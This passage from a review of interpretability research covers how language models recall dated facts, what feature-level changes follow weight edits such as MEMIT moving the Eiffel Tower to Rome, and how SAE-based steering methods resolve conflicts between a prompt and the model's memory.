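Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, attributed the selection of an answer by date to a few attention heads. They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, and the smaller Phi-3-mini. They built circuits from whole attention heads and whole MLP layers. For each circuit, they compared a prompt such as "In 1999, Lionel Messi was a member of sports team" with the same prompt for another year, and kept the connections that contributed most to the right answer. They did this for 1999, 2004 and 2009, and for facts without a date, such as the colour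 of a fruit's inside.

In Llama 2, one head in layer 15 and one in layer 18 occurred in almost every circuit for dated facts and in none for undated ones. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads. The same heads appeared, though less prominently, when the prompt identified 2004 as the year of the Athens Olympics. They then set the heads' output to zero and measured the average probability of the right answer among a list of candidates:

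| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts | Undated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The effect is selective but small. Phi's larger drop comes almost entirely from one of seven categories, national defence budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Without that category, the average falls by only 0.7 points. In Llama 2, the removal lowered the probability of the correct president only from 80.7% to 75.6%, so other parts of the model must be able to supply the date. The sizes of these drops can't be compared with those in the transcoder study, because setting a head to zero is a much milder change than strongly reversing 31 features.

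Park and colleagues also used the layer 18 head to correct an error. Llama 2 answered a question about Russia's president with "Vladimir Putin" when the right answer for the year was Dmitry Medvedev. They recorded the head's value on prompts that the model answered correctly, such as one about South Korea's president in 2009, and added it while the model processed the question about Russia. The model then answered "Dmitry Medvedev". A value taken from a prompt about South Korea is unlikely to contain Medvedev's name, so the head probably supplied the year and other parts of the model supplied the name.

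### Do the two accounts conflict?

The studies mostly describe different parts of one process. Park and colleagues found MLP layers in the circuits for both dated and undated facts, and concluded that only the attention heads were specific to time. But an MLP layer can contribute to both kinds of fact even if some of its features contribute to only one. When Govindan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma, the layer 14 MLP appeared in both kinds of circuit, yet the transcoder for that layer contains features that respond to particular years.

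In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) show how attention and MLP layers could both help a model use a date to recall a fact. They gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and blocked attention to the year from different positions. Blocking it from the subject harmed recall most in the early and middle layers, while blocking it from the final position harmed recall from the middle layers onwards. The date therefore reaches the answer by two routes, one through the subject and one directly to the final position.

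When the date acts through the subject, it changes what the model represents at the subject token. Niwa and colleagues copied the vector at that token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with a different year. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered that of the second year's, and hardly affected answers from other years. In Pythia, the athlete's name was enough to look up the sport, but for a dated fact the lookup key seems to be the subject and the year together.

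On the direct route, attention brings the year to the final position, where upper MLP layers turn it into a preference for one answer. Niwa and colleagues transferred only this part of the attention signal between prompts, which recovered 37% to 49% of the difference in scores between the two answers. When they held the final position's MLP outputs fixed, the same transfer recovered at most 1%. When they opened only one route at a time, the two routes' effects added up to within 7% of the effect with both open.

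This suggests a sequence in which early MLP features represent the year, attention heads carry it to the subject or the final position, and MLP layers at that position use it to favour an answer. The layers in Llama 2 fit this sequence, since injecting a year worked up to layer 14 and the temporal heads are in layers 15 and 18. Gemma fits less well, because the method of Park and colleagues picks out heads in layers 0, 2 and 7, and those in layers 0 and 2 come too early to carry anything from features in layers 4 to 7. The method finds no temporal heads in Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-1B. To confirm the sequence, a study would have to change the year features in one model and check whether the heads' output changes.

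### Retrieving a dated fact or favouring a period

In a question that starts with "In 2022", the model processes the year before the subject, so a feature on the year token can only supply the year to later computation, not represent who won a particular award that year. Any features for the dated fact itself would be on the subject token or later, and Govindan and colleagues excluded those positions by keeping only features on the year.

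The later computation could use the year to retrieve the right fact, or just to raise the scores of names that are common in texts about that year. *Summing Up the Facts* describes heads that contribute separately to an answer's score, and a date could add one more contribution. In a made-up example, "president of Russia" adds 3 to the score of every past or present holder of the office, and "2009" adds 2 to the score of every politician who was often in the news that year.

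| Name | From "president of Russia" | From "2009" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Putin | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Yeltsin | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Obama | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The association between 2009 and the names common in texts about that year rules out Yeltsin without any stored fact about who was president. It can't separate Medvedev, the president, from Putin, who was prime minister. For many awards and sports titles, the winner's name is common mainly in texts about the right year, so this kind of association would often be enough to select the correct answer. A correct answer on ChronosAlign is therefore weak evidence that the model retrieved a fact tied to a date.

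Models have representations of years that work through associations in text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there", which calls for "was". They found that the choice of tense closely followed how often years and tenses occur together in the training data. In layers 4 to 22 of OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a single direction on the year's last token controlled the tense. The year features in Gemma's late layers could work in a similar way. A feature that fires both on "2020" and on the names of people prominent that year may simply make those names more likely.

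The best evidence for retrieval is a control by Niwa and colleagues. For each pair of years, they took the change that the date causes at the subject token, averaged it over other subjects, and added the average to the subject they were testing. If the date had only a general effect, this should have worked as well as the subject's own vector for that year. The average produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of what the date changes on this route is specific to the subject.

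They did not run this control on the direct route, and the year features in Gemma can work without the route through the subject. Govindan and colleagues also asked questions with the year at the end, where the subject token comes too early to be affected by it. Changing the common features there lowered the F1 score for 2022 to 0.298, almost the same score as before. How much this weakens the case that models retrieve a dated fact may depend on the relation. In the models that Niwa and colleagues tested, the route through the subject accounted for 64% to 75% of the two routes' combined effect for political and other positions, but only 20% to 46% for membership of a sports team, so the case is stronger for positions than for team membership.

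## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome: which features change when a fact is edited

Another way to find the features behind a fact is to edit the fact in the model's weights and see which features change. ROME could already make such edits in 2022. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, September 2026) compares attribution graphs from before and after an edit to see which features changed. Its main example changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in Gemma-2-2B. If the fact is stored in a band of MLP layers, an edit there should replace the features that represented it.

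### How MEMIT writes a fact

Friedman and Song edit the model with MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. ROME changes one MLP layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over a band, which in this case is layers 3 to 10. It first uses gradient descent to find a vector $z$ that would make the model answer "Rome" if it replaced $h^{10}$, the residual stream at the subject token after layer 10. It then works upwards through the band and changes each MLP layer's output weights so that layer $\ell$ adds a share of the remaining difference:

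$$r^{\ell} = \frac{z - h^{10}}{10 - \ell + 1}$$

Layer 3 adds an eighth of the difference, layer 4 adds a seventh of the remainder, and so on until layer 10 adds whatever is left, so each layer contributes about an eighth of the total. The method recalculates $h^{10}$ after each change. It can also edit many facts at once, and after 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions.

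### From one edit to a list of features

The procedure in *Circuit-Diff* has six steps:

1. Edit a single fact with MEMIT.
2. Build an attribution graph of the same prompt for the original model and for the edited one, using the same cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 426,000 features. The first graph traces influence on "Paris" and the second traces influence on "Rome".
3. Compare each feature's activation at each position before the edit ($a$) and after it ($a'$), using $\delta = (a' - a)/\max(a, a')$. A feature with $\delta = 1$ has appeared, and one with $\delta = -1$ has disappeared.
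4. Run both models on neighbouring facts, which share the relation and the old answer but have other subjects, such as another landmark in Paris. The edit should not affect these facts, so any changes in activation are side effects. Keep only the features that change more on the edited prompt than 99% of features do on the neighbouring ones.
5. Rank the gained and lost features separately by $|\delta|$ times the change in their influence on the answer.
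6. Patch the top features in the original model, to see whether the gained ones raise "Rome" and the lost ones support "Paris".

An invented example shows why the filter is necessary. Suppose the threshold from the neighbouring facts is 0.5.

| Feature | Before | After | $\delta$ | Change in influence | Passes filter | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris museums | 5 | 0 | −1 | −0.08 | Yes | 0.08 |
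| Italy | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.05 |
| Towers | 4 | 3 | −0.25 | −0.04 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Commas | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | No | |

Without the filter, the "commas" feature would rank second among the gained features, with a score of 0.02, because even a tiny increase from zero counts as a complete change.

### How much of the graph changes

Friedman and Song counted the changes over 500 edits. The table gives gains as a share of the edited model's graph and losses as a share of the original model's graph.

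| Definition of a change | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rose or fell | 96.2% | 48.2% |
| Feature appeared or disappeared | 94.4% | 27.2% |
| Change also passed the filter | 14.0% | 3.2% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that the edited model's graph has about 13 times as many nodes as the original, since the nodes they share make up 72.8% of the original graph but only 5.6% of the edited one. It seems unlikely that changing one landmark's location requires so many new features. More likely, the edit produces vectors unlike those the transcoder was trained on, and many features fire weakly in response. The filtered features seem more relevant, since they are two to three times as common among the most influential nodes as in the whole graph.

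For each of 24 edits, Friedman and Song patched the top 5% of the ranked features together and compared the result with patching the same number of features chosen only by their influence in the graph. The figures below are changes in the answer's score relative to the average score of all words.

| Test | Features ranked by the edit | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no filter | 9.98 | 5.90 |
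| Raise the new answer, filtered | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no filter | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, filtered | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing the graphs therefore helps to find features that promote the new answer, but it gives no clear gain for features that support the old one, because an ordinary graph of the original model already identifies them about as well. Both methods used whichever strength and range of layers worked best for each set. The strengths went up to eight times normal, so the scores show more about what the features can do at high strengths than about their usual contribution.

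Single features had little effect. The choice of ranking formula hardly mattered, except that a formula based only on how a feature's outgoing connections changed did no better than random selection.

### What changed between Paris and Rome

After the edit, Gemma's top answer was "Rome". The new features are in two groups, one at the subject token in layers 7 to 10 and the other at the final position in late layers. The lost features are mostly at the final position in layers 15 to 25, with some at the words "in the" just before it. Edits that moved the Taj Mahal from Islam to Christianity and the Pentium II from Intel to Microsoft produced the same layout.

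Friedman and Song read the features directly from the transcoder's public pages, without writing labels of their own. These are some of the highest-ranked ones for the Eiffel Tower:

| Change | Layer | Words the feature promotes | Text on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 18 | "le" and other French fragments | The Grand Palais in Paris |
| Lost | 20 | No clear pattern | The Louvre in Paris |
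| Lost | 19 | "department", "departments" | The events of 1789 |
| Gained | 17 | "Italy", "Italians" | Lists of countries |
| Gained | 19 | "Caesar", "legion" | Descent from the emperor Trajan |
| Gained | 20 | "Eternal" | Romulus and Remus |
| Gained | 22 | "R" and unclear fragments | Rival popes in Rome and Avignon |

They conclude that the edit changed features for each city's history and associations as well as its name. The Caesar feature supports this, since it promotes words about ancient Rome that would be wrong answers to the prompt. The evidence for a papacy feature is weaker. In its example text, it fires most strongly on the word "in" just before "Rome", and one of the fragments it promotes is "R". It could be a feature that predicts "Rome", with an example that happens to mention popes.

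After the edit, the "Italy" feature in layer 17 is active at the subject token, so the model represents the Eiffel Tower itself as Italian, as the MLP-centred picture would predict. But few of the lost features are at that token, where the same picture would place the old attribute. The edit seems to have added Italy there without clearly removing France.

### Features that may mark the editing itself

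Some of the top features have no apparent connection to either city. Friedman and Song checked how often each one recurred among the 15 highest-ranked gained or lost features across 25 edits. The French feature in layer 18 recurred only in the other edits about French facts, as expected of a feature for knowledge about France. On unrelated subjects, a layer 7 feature was among the top features in 12 edits, a layer 25 feature in 11 edits, and a layer 5 feature in five edits. The public pages for these three features show no clear meaning. The layer 7 feature, which is the second-ranked new feature for the Eiffel Tower, promotes "pu", "rap" and "inge".

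The features in layers 5 and 7 are active at the subject token, within the range of layers that MEMIT edits. Friedman and Song suggest that these features respond to the edit rather than to the fact, and advise readers to discount them.

Research on the edited weights makes this explanation more plausible. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this pattern can reveal which layer was edited. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for what edits of different facts have in common. They trained one mask that sets between 4.5% and 15.3% of an edited layer's weights to zero, and applied it to ROME and MEMIT edits in three models. On edits not used to train the mask, the model again preferred the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases. When they applied the mask while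 making new ROME edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Different edits therefore depend heavily on the same weights, and features that respond to what the edits share would recur whichever fact was edited.

### Does the result confirm that MLP layers store the fact?

The band of new features is at the subject token and in roughly the layers that the MLP-centred picture predicts, but MEMIT made its edit there, so the location is not direct evidence for that picture. MEMIT also optimized the vector to make the model answer "Rome", so some change in the features that lead to the answer was inevitable. The same location would have changed even if the original model had stored the fact elsewhere. Earlier work had found that causal tracing does not predict the best layer to edit.

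The transcoder causes a further problem, because it learned to predict the MLP outputs of the original model. Suppose $W$ is the output matrix of the first edited layer, $k$ is the neuron activity that it reads at the subject token, and $\Delta W$ is the edit. Nothing before this layer has changed, so the transcoder receives the same input as before and makes the same prediction, $\hat{y}$. The error term absorbs the entire change in the layer's output:

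$$\varepsilon' = (W + \Delta W)k - \hat{y} = \varepsilon + \Delta W k$$

$\Delta W k$ is now part of the residual stream, so features in later layers can respond to it. The new features in layers 7 to 10 therefore respond to what MEMIT wrote, while the edited lookup itself is hidden in error nodes. This may also explain why the new features start at layer 7 although the edit starts at layer 3. The residual stream contains about an eighth of the intended change when it reaches layer 4 and about half when it reaches layer 7.

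As expected, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 over 20 edits on the edited prompt and its rewordings, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on neighbouring facts. For the Eiffel Tower, the edited model's replacement score was 0.49, so about half of the influence on "Rome" came through error nodes. With ten edits in one model, the typical score fell from 0.47 to 0.36.

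Friedman and Song tried to repair the transcoder by training it further on the edited model's activity on Wikipedia text. Training stopped after 100 steps because the transcoder already met their target, and the scores barely recovered. A single edit barely changes the model's activity on general text, so the transcoder had little to learn from it.

### Is the old fact still there?

Holmov and colleagues' results suggest that ROME and MEMIT leave much of the old fact in place. The mask can only remove weights and is the same for every fact, so it can't supply thousands of different original answers. Those answers must still be available from the rest of the model.

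They attribute the success of edits to what they call overattention. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited MLP layer's contribution to the new answer about 35 times as large as its normal contribution to the original one. Later attention layers then added far more to the new answer than they normally would, while later MLP layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the attention layers' excess contribution. However, these measurements cover only what attention layers write, so they don't show where the heads attend. Heads with unchanged attention patterns would also write more if the vector they copy had become much larger. The evidence supports the view that the new signal is large enough to overwhelm the old one, whether or not the heads shift their attention toward it.

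*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from cases where an edited model reverts to its original answer. In these cases, some later attention heads still carry information about the original answer to the final position. In the Eiffel Tower graph, the edit mainly removed Paris features at the final position, as would happen if the new signal outweighed the old one on the way there.

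None of this rules out storage in MLP layers, since an edit can add a strong signal without changing what a layer already stores. The best support for such storage from editing comes from comparing edits at different locations. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) taught Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. They used ordinary gradient training and varied which parts of the model it could change. They trained the MLP layers where a probe's ability to read an athlete's sport rises most steeply, the parts that causal tracing picks out, random parts, or the whole model.

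Edits to the lookup layers held up best. On multiple-choice questions, which the training had not used, the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits elsewhere. When Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes, accuracy on the other half returned to only about 20%, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. Probes also detected less of the original sport in the early layers. The advantage mostly disappeared when they changed the sport of a whole group, such as every basketball player, instead of selected athletes. Still, the choice of MLP layers affects how thoroughly an edit replaces a fact, which is better evidence that the lookup happens in those layers than a successful edit alone.

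### What an unforced test would need

A fairer test would let training decide which weights to change. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 invented facts about which actors appeared together in films, without restricting the changes to a band of layers. They then ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights at selected token positions. Using them only at the first actor's name and at the final token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two positions restored almost none of it.

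The new facts therefore reached the answer by two routes: the model added the information at the name, as the MLP-centred picture describes, and retrieved it at the final token. In Gemma 1.1 and Llama 3, the second route was much stronger than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and it relied on MLP layers in the last quarter of the model together with the matrices that write attention's output. MEMIT never changes these parts of Gemma-2-2B, so it couldn't have revealed such a route. However, facts learned in brief fine-tuning may be stored differently from those learned in the original training, so this doesn't prove that Gemma normally recalls the Eiffel Tower's location in its last layers.

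The test would also need edits at other locations for comparison. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a model answer more truthfully by editing 16 attention heads. Optimised edits to randomly chosen heads often worked as well as edits to the heads a probe had identified. For facts, Hase and colleagues found that ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability at every GPT-J layer they tested except the last. The Eiffel Tower edit could probably also succeed outside layers 3 to 10. If the same Paris features then disappeared, that would be evidence about how the model produces its answer, not about where it stores the fact.

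The third requirement is a dictionary that fits the changed model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They keep the original MLP layer and train a small transcoder $T$ to supply only the difference:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{original}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{changed}}(x)$$

New lookups would then appear as features of $T$ instead of being counted in error nodes. Hu and colleagues used the method to compare a mathematics model with a version trained to reason at length. The original model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. Adding adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, although on average no more than ten adapter features per layer were active at a time.

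The adapters capture only changes to MLP layers, so a study of facts would have to measure changes to attention separately, for instance by grafting weights as Nief and colleagues did. It would also have to train the adapters on text about the new facts, probably many at once, because Friedman and Song's transcoder learned nothing about a single edit.

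## When the text contradicts memory: features of knowledge conflict

MEMIT replaces a fact by changing a model's weights, but a false statement in the prompt can have the same effect with the weights unchanged. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used 10,000 facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. Adding it made the false answer more probable than the true one in 96% of cases.

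The text supplies the contextual answer, "Google", but without such a text the model gives the memorised answer, "Apple". Researchers call this disagreement a knowledge conflict. The MLP-centred picture explains only how the model arrives at "Apple". The MLP layers might look up "Apple" regardless of the surrounding text, in which case a later step has to choose between the two answers, or the text might prevent the lookup.

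### How datasets create a conflict

Studies that use SAEs mostly rely on two question-answering datasets, NQSwap and Macnoise. Each item has a question, a passage that supports the true answer, and an altered passage that supports a false one. In an item about the iPhone, for example, the altered passage would name Google where the original named Apple. Three worked examples before each question show the model the answer format. Their passages agree with the model's memory, so they don't indicate whether to follow the passage or memory when they conflict.

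Larger models follow the text less consistently than GPT-2 small. On NQSwap's altered passages, Llama3-8B gave the contextual answer 42.7% of the time and the memorised answer 26.6% of the time. The remaining answers did not exactly match either one. This variation lets researchers compare the model's activity when it follows the passage with its activity when it doesn't.

### Detecting the conflict

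Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained linear probes on the vector at the final position to distinguish altered passages from original ones. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes did no better than chance in the early layers. Accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% in layer 14.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a second set of probes, using only altered passages, to predict which answer the model would give. These probes improved until layer 16. They infer that the model first detects the conflict and then selects a source. The two-layer gap between the two sets of probes is weak evidence for that order, since the layer where a probe works best may not be the layer where the model uses the information.

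### SPARE: steering the choice with SAE features

The same group used these results to build SPARE, a method that steers a model towards either answer. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, describe how it selects features:

1. Run the model on altered passages, record the SAE features at the final position, and sort the cases by whether the model gave the contextual or the memorised answer.
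2. Calculate the mutual information between each feature's activation and the type of answer, which measures how much the activation reveals about the choice. Keep the highest-scoring features until they account for a set share of the total, such as 7% for Llama3-8B.
3. Assign each remaining feature to the type of answer for which its average activation is higher.

To steer the model towards memory, SPARE reduces the context features and raises the memory features. Let $z_i$ be a feature's current activation. Let $c_i$ be a context feature's average when the model gives the contextual answer, and $m_i$ a memory feature's average when it gives the memorised one. Each is zero for features in the other group. The edit to the residual stream vector $h$ is

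$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, c_i), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(m_i - z_i, 0)$$

$$h' = h + \alpha \Big( \sum_i z_i^+ d_i - \sum_i z_i^- d_i \Big)$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The edit leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. When Zhao and colleagues inserted an edited reconstruction instead, accuracy fell almost to zero.

Suppose a context feature has an activation of 3 and an average of 2, and a memory feature has an activation of 1 and an average of 4. With $\alpha = 1$, SPARE subtracts 2 from the first and adds 3 to the second, giving 1 and 4, both ordinary values. With $\alpha = 2$, the strength used for Llama3-8B, it doubles both changes, giving −1 and 7. The context feature is now negative and the memory feature is well past its average, so the edit has the same weakness as the strong steering of features for known and unknown names.

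The table below gives the percentage of Llama3-8B's answers that matched the target exactly. ActAdd adds the average difference between the two kinds of case to the residual stream, without using a dictionary. CAD compares the model's word probabilities with and without the passage and exaggerates the difference. "Worked examples" means examples that demonstrate the desired choice.

| Method | NQSwap, towards memory | NQSwap, towards context | Macnoise, towards memory | Macnoise, towards context |
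|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 42.7 | 19.0 | 69.4 |
| ActAdd | 37.9 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 73.0 |
| CAD | 33.7 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
| Worked examples | 43.7 | 73.4 | 29.5 | 51.8 |
| SPARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 30.7 | 92.2 |

SPARE did best in all twelve comparisons, which covered three models, two datasets and both directions. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.4 to 24 points. Zhao and colleagues summarise the gains as 10% over other steering methods and 15% over contrastive decoding methods such as CAD.

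The dictionary seems to help mainly because it lets SPARE adapt the edit to each input. When Zhao and colleagues added and subtracted the average activations without checking how active each feature already was, the results were close to those without steering.

SPARE edits layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B, near the layers where the probes worked best. *REAL* (2025), which reuses SPARE's vectors, reports gains with a wider set that also includes layers 5, 11 and 12. The conflict probes are still at chance at layer 5, so the model's choice between text and memory may depend partly on information that those probes miss.

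### Key paths: steering with fewer features

SPARE may change many more features than it needs to. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, steered SPARE's features one at a time in two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Most had little effect, but a few worked better alone than all the selected features in the layer together. Ranking features by mutual information did not identify these few well. In layer 30, the most effective feature ranked below many weak ones.

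Their method, KPI, steers only towards the contextual answer. In each of a range of layers, it takes the ten context features with the highest mutual information and amplifies them one at a time on ten questions. For each amplified feature, it records the five features whose activation rises most in that layer and in each later layer. This gives a graph with an arrow from each amplified feature to the features recorded for it. Features with many incoming arrows become candidates. KPI then finds the "key layer", where a single candidate changes the most answers, and steers the candidates in that layer and the layers before it.

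The method selected between 8 and 15 features for each model and dataset, while SPARE may need more than 50 in a single layer. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on questions where the model had ignored the altered passage. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which steering produced the passage's answer.

| Model | NQSwap, SPARE | NQSwap, KPI | Macnoise, SPARE | Macnoise, KPI |
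|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 43.0 | 75.8 |

The average rose from 56.7% to 66.8%, a gain of about 10 points that Zhang and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 18%. Much of the gain comes from Gemma on Macnoise, and without that case the average gain is 5.6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute SPARE's poor result there to its choice of layers, so the methods differ in more than the number of features they use. KPI also only adds features, while SPARE adds some and removes others.

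The methods differ more clearly in their side effects. When the passage agreed with Gemma's memory on NQSwap, the model answered correctly every time without steering, 76.8% of the time with SPARE and 99.2% of the time with KPI. Zhang and colleagues also tested the features on FaithEval, a dataset with more elaborate false passages. Llama-3.1-8B followed these passages 48.0% of the time without steering. SPARE was meant to raise this figure but lowered it to between 11% and 13%, while KPI raised it to about 60%.

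There is only weak evidence that the "path" is a sequence of distinct steps. These SAEs describe the residual stream, where anything added in one layer tends to persist into the next. A feature amplified in layer 26 can therefore activate a similar feature in layer 27 with no MLP computation between them. Zhang and colleagues found features with similar directions in the layers around layer 28, Gemma's key layer. Adding the direction of the main layer 28 feature in earlier layers also worked about as well as adding it in layer 28. At least part of the path could therefore be a single direction that the SAEs detect in several layers.

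### Conflict, preference or content

The selected features could represent the conflict itself, a preference for one source, or the content of one of the answers. Content is the easiest to rule out as a general explanation, because SPARE uses the same small set of features for every question, yet the steered model gives a different memorised answer to each. The features must therefore change how the model uses information available elsewhere.

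When Zhang and colleagues amplified the main layer 28 feature in Gemma, most attention heads in a later layer attended more to the words of the answer given in the text. An attribution graph with frozen attention can't explain this kind of copying.

Neither steering study used enough conditions to distinguish between the other possibilities. The table below shows the expected activity of three idealised features.

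| What the feature represents | True passage | False passage, model follows it | False passage, model answers from memory | Altered passage about a fact the model never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with memory | Off | On | On | Off |
| Altered text | Off | On | On | On |
| Preference for the passage | On or off | On | Off | On |

The conflict probes were trained to separate true passages from false ones, so they could be detecting that a passage reads oddly after the swap rather than that it contradicts the model's memory. Altered passages about facts the model hasn't learned would test this, because they contain the same kind of swap but don't conflict with its memory.

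SPARE selects its features by comparing cases where the model follows a false passage with cases where it answers from memory despite one. A pure conflict detector would be equally active in both, so it would have no mutual information with the choice and SPARE would not select it. But the features SPARE does select aren't independent of the conflict signal. When Zhao and colleagues steered Llama3-8B towards memory in layer 15, their probes immediately became worse at detecting the conflict, while steering towards the passage made the probes better at it.

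A feature might also predict the choice only because it identifies the type of question. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied conflicts in models that accept both text and images. When the passage was false, Ministral-3-8B gave the memorised answer to 88.8% of questions about which country a named building is in, but to none of those about a celebrity's birth year. In a dataset that mixed the two, a feature for questions about countries would have high mutual information with the choice even if it did not influence that choice. Selecting features within a single relation would remove this confound. The same concern applies to features for familiar names, since a model may rely on memory more often for subjects it has learned a lot about.

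Steering helps rule out features that only predict whether the model will follow the text or its memory, but strong steering can also break the model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) proposes testing features alone and in groups, at several strengths, and against random directions with matching geometry. In one of its experiments, suppressing three features together produced sentences with placeholders in place of content. A strict detector found this in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions.

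SPARE's ablations are similarly ambiguous. When Zhao and colleagues removed the features for the unwanted answer without adding features for the other answer, the model gave neither answer to any question. If the removed features had represented only a preference, the model should have switched to the other source at least some of the time. The features may also support answering in general, or the removal may have been strong enough to damage the vector.

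Zhang and colleagues' tests of single features provide part of the missing control. Many features had little effect when amplified in the same way, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain why a few worked. In Gemma, six of the eight features chosen on the Macnoise dataset were also among the eleven chosen on NQSwap, as one would expect of a general preference for the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, only three of ten recurred.

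### Conflict makes the last layer more concentrated

A conflict also changes the overall shape of the model's activity. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, compared true with false contexts and measured how unevenly the final vector's activity is spread over its coordinates. They describe an uneven vector as sparse. For a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, let $p_i = h_i^2 / \sum_j h_j^2$ be the share of its squared length in coordinate $i$. Their four measures are:

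- Top-5% energy and top-10% energy, which are the total shares of the largest 5% and 10% of coordinates.
- Effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)/d$, which is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and falls as a few come to dominate.
- Hoyer sparsity, $(\sqrt{d} - \lVert h \rVert_1 / \lVert h \rVert_2)/(\sqrt{d} - 1)$, which is 0 if all coordinates are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero.

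The table shows these measures for two invented 20-coordinate vectors and gives the average change that Jin and colleagues found under conflict in Qwen2.5-3B.

| Measure | Twenty 1s | Two 3s and eighteen 1s | Change under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5% energy | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.06 |
| Top-10% energy | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| Effective rank | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.00 | 0.14 | +0.04 |

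All four changes mean that the vector is more concentrated. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in larger Qwen models and in Llama-3.1-70B.

This kind of sparsity is unrelated to the sparsity of a dictionary, which concerns how many features are active. If the only active feature in an SAE writes equally to all 20 coordinates, the dictionary's description is as sparse as possible, but the vector is completely spread out by all four measures. A concentrated final vector is therefore not evidence that fewer facts or features are involved.

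The effect is also not specific to conflict, since the final vector became more concentrated with harder mathematics problems, extra answer options and longer texts. Jin and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-1.5B about the colour of a mango's inside after different kinds of context. Top-5% energy was 0.572 after a true statement about bananas, 0.598 after a false one and 0.760 after a single random word. The random word raised the measure far more than the false statement did, although it contradicts nothing. Jin and colleagues interpret concentration as a sign of difficult or unfamiliar input, which fits these results better than interpreting it as a sign of conflict.

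Concentration also varies with which answer the model gives. Zhao and colleagues found that the residual stream in later layers of Llama3-8B was more concentrated when the model gave the answer from the passage than when it gave the memorised one. The passage was false in both cases, so the presence of a conflict can't explain the difference.

### Where the two answers compete

The true and false answers could compete at the subject token, in the attention heads or at the final position. Ortu and colleagues traced both answers through GPT-2 small by converting its internal vectors to word scores. In early layers, the true answer scored highest at the subject, "iPhone", and the false answer scored highest at the false attribute, "Google". At the second mention of the subject, the first MLP layer raised the true answer's average score from 0.90 to 1.93. The model therefore still did some lookup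 after the false statement.

At the final position, the false answer, "Google", scored higher than "Apple" after layer 5, and attention contributed more to this lead than the MLP layers did. The most active heads all attended to "Google". Those that favoured "Apple" did so mainly by lowering the score of "Google", not by retrieving "Apple" from the subject. Whether the model gives the memorised answer thus depends on how strongly it suppresses copying as well as on the lookup.

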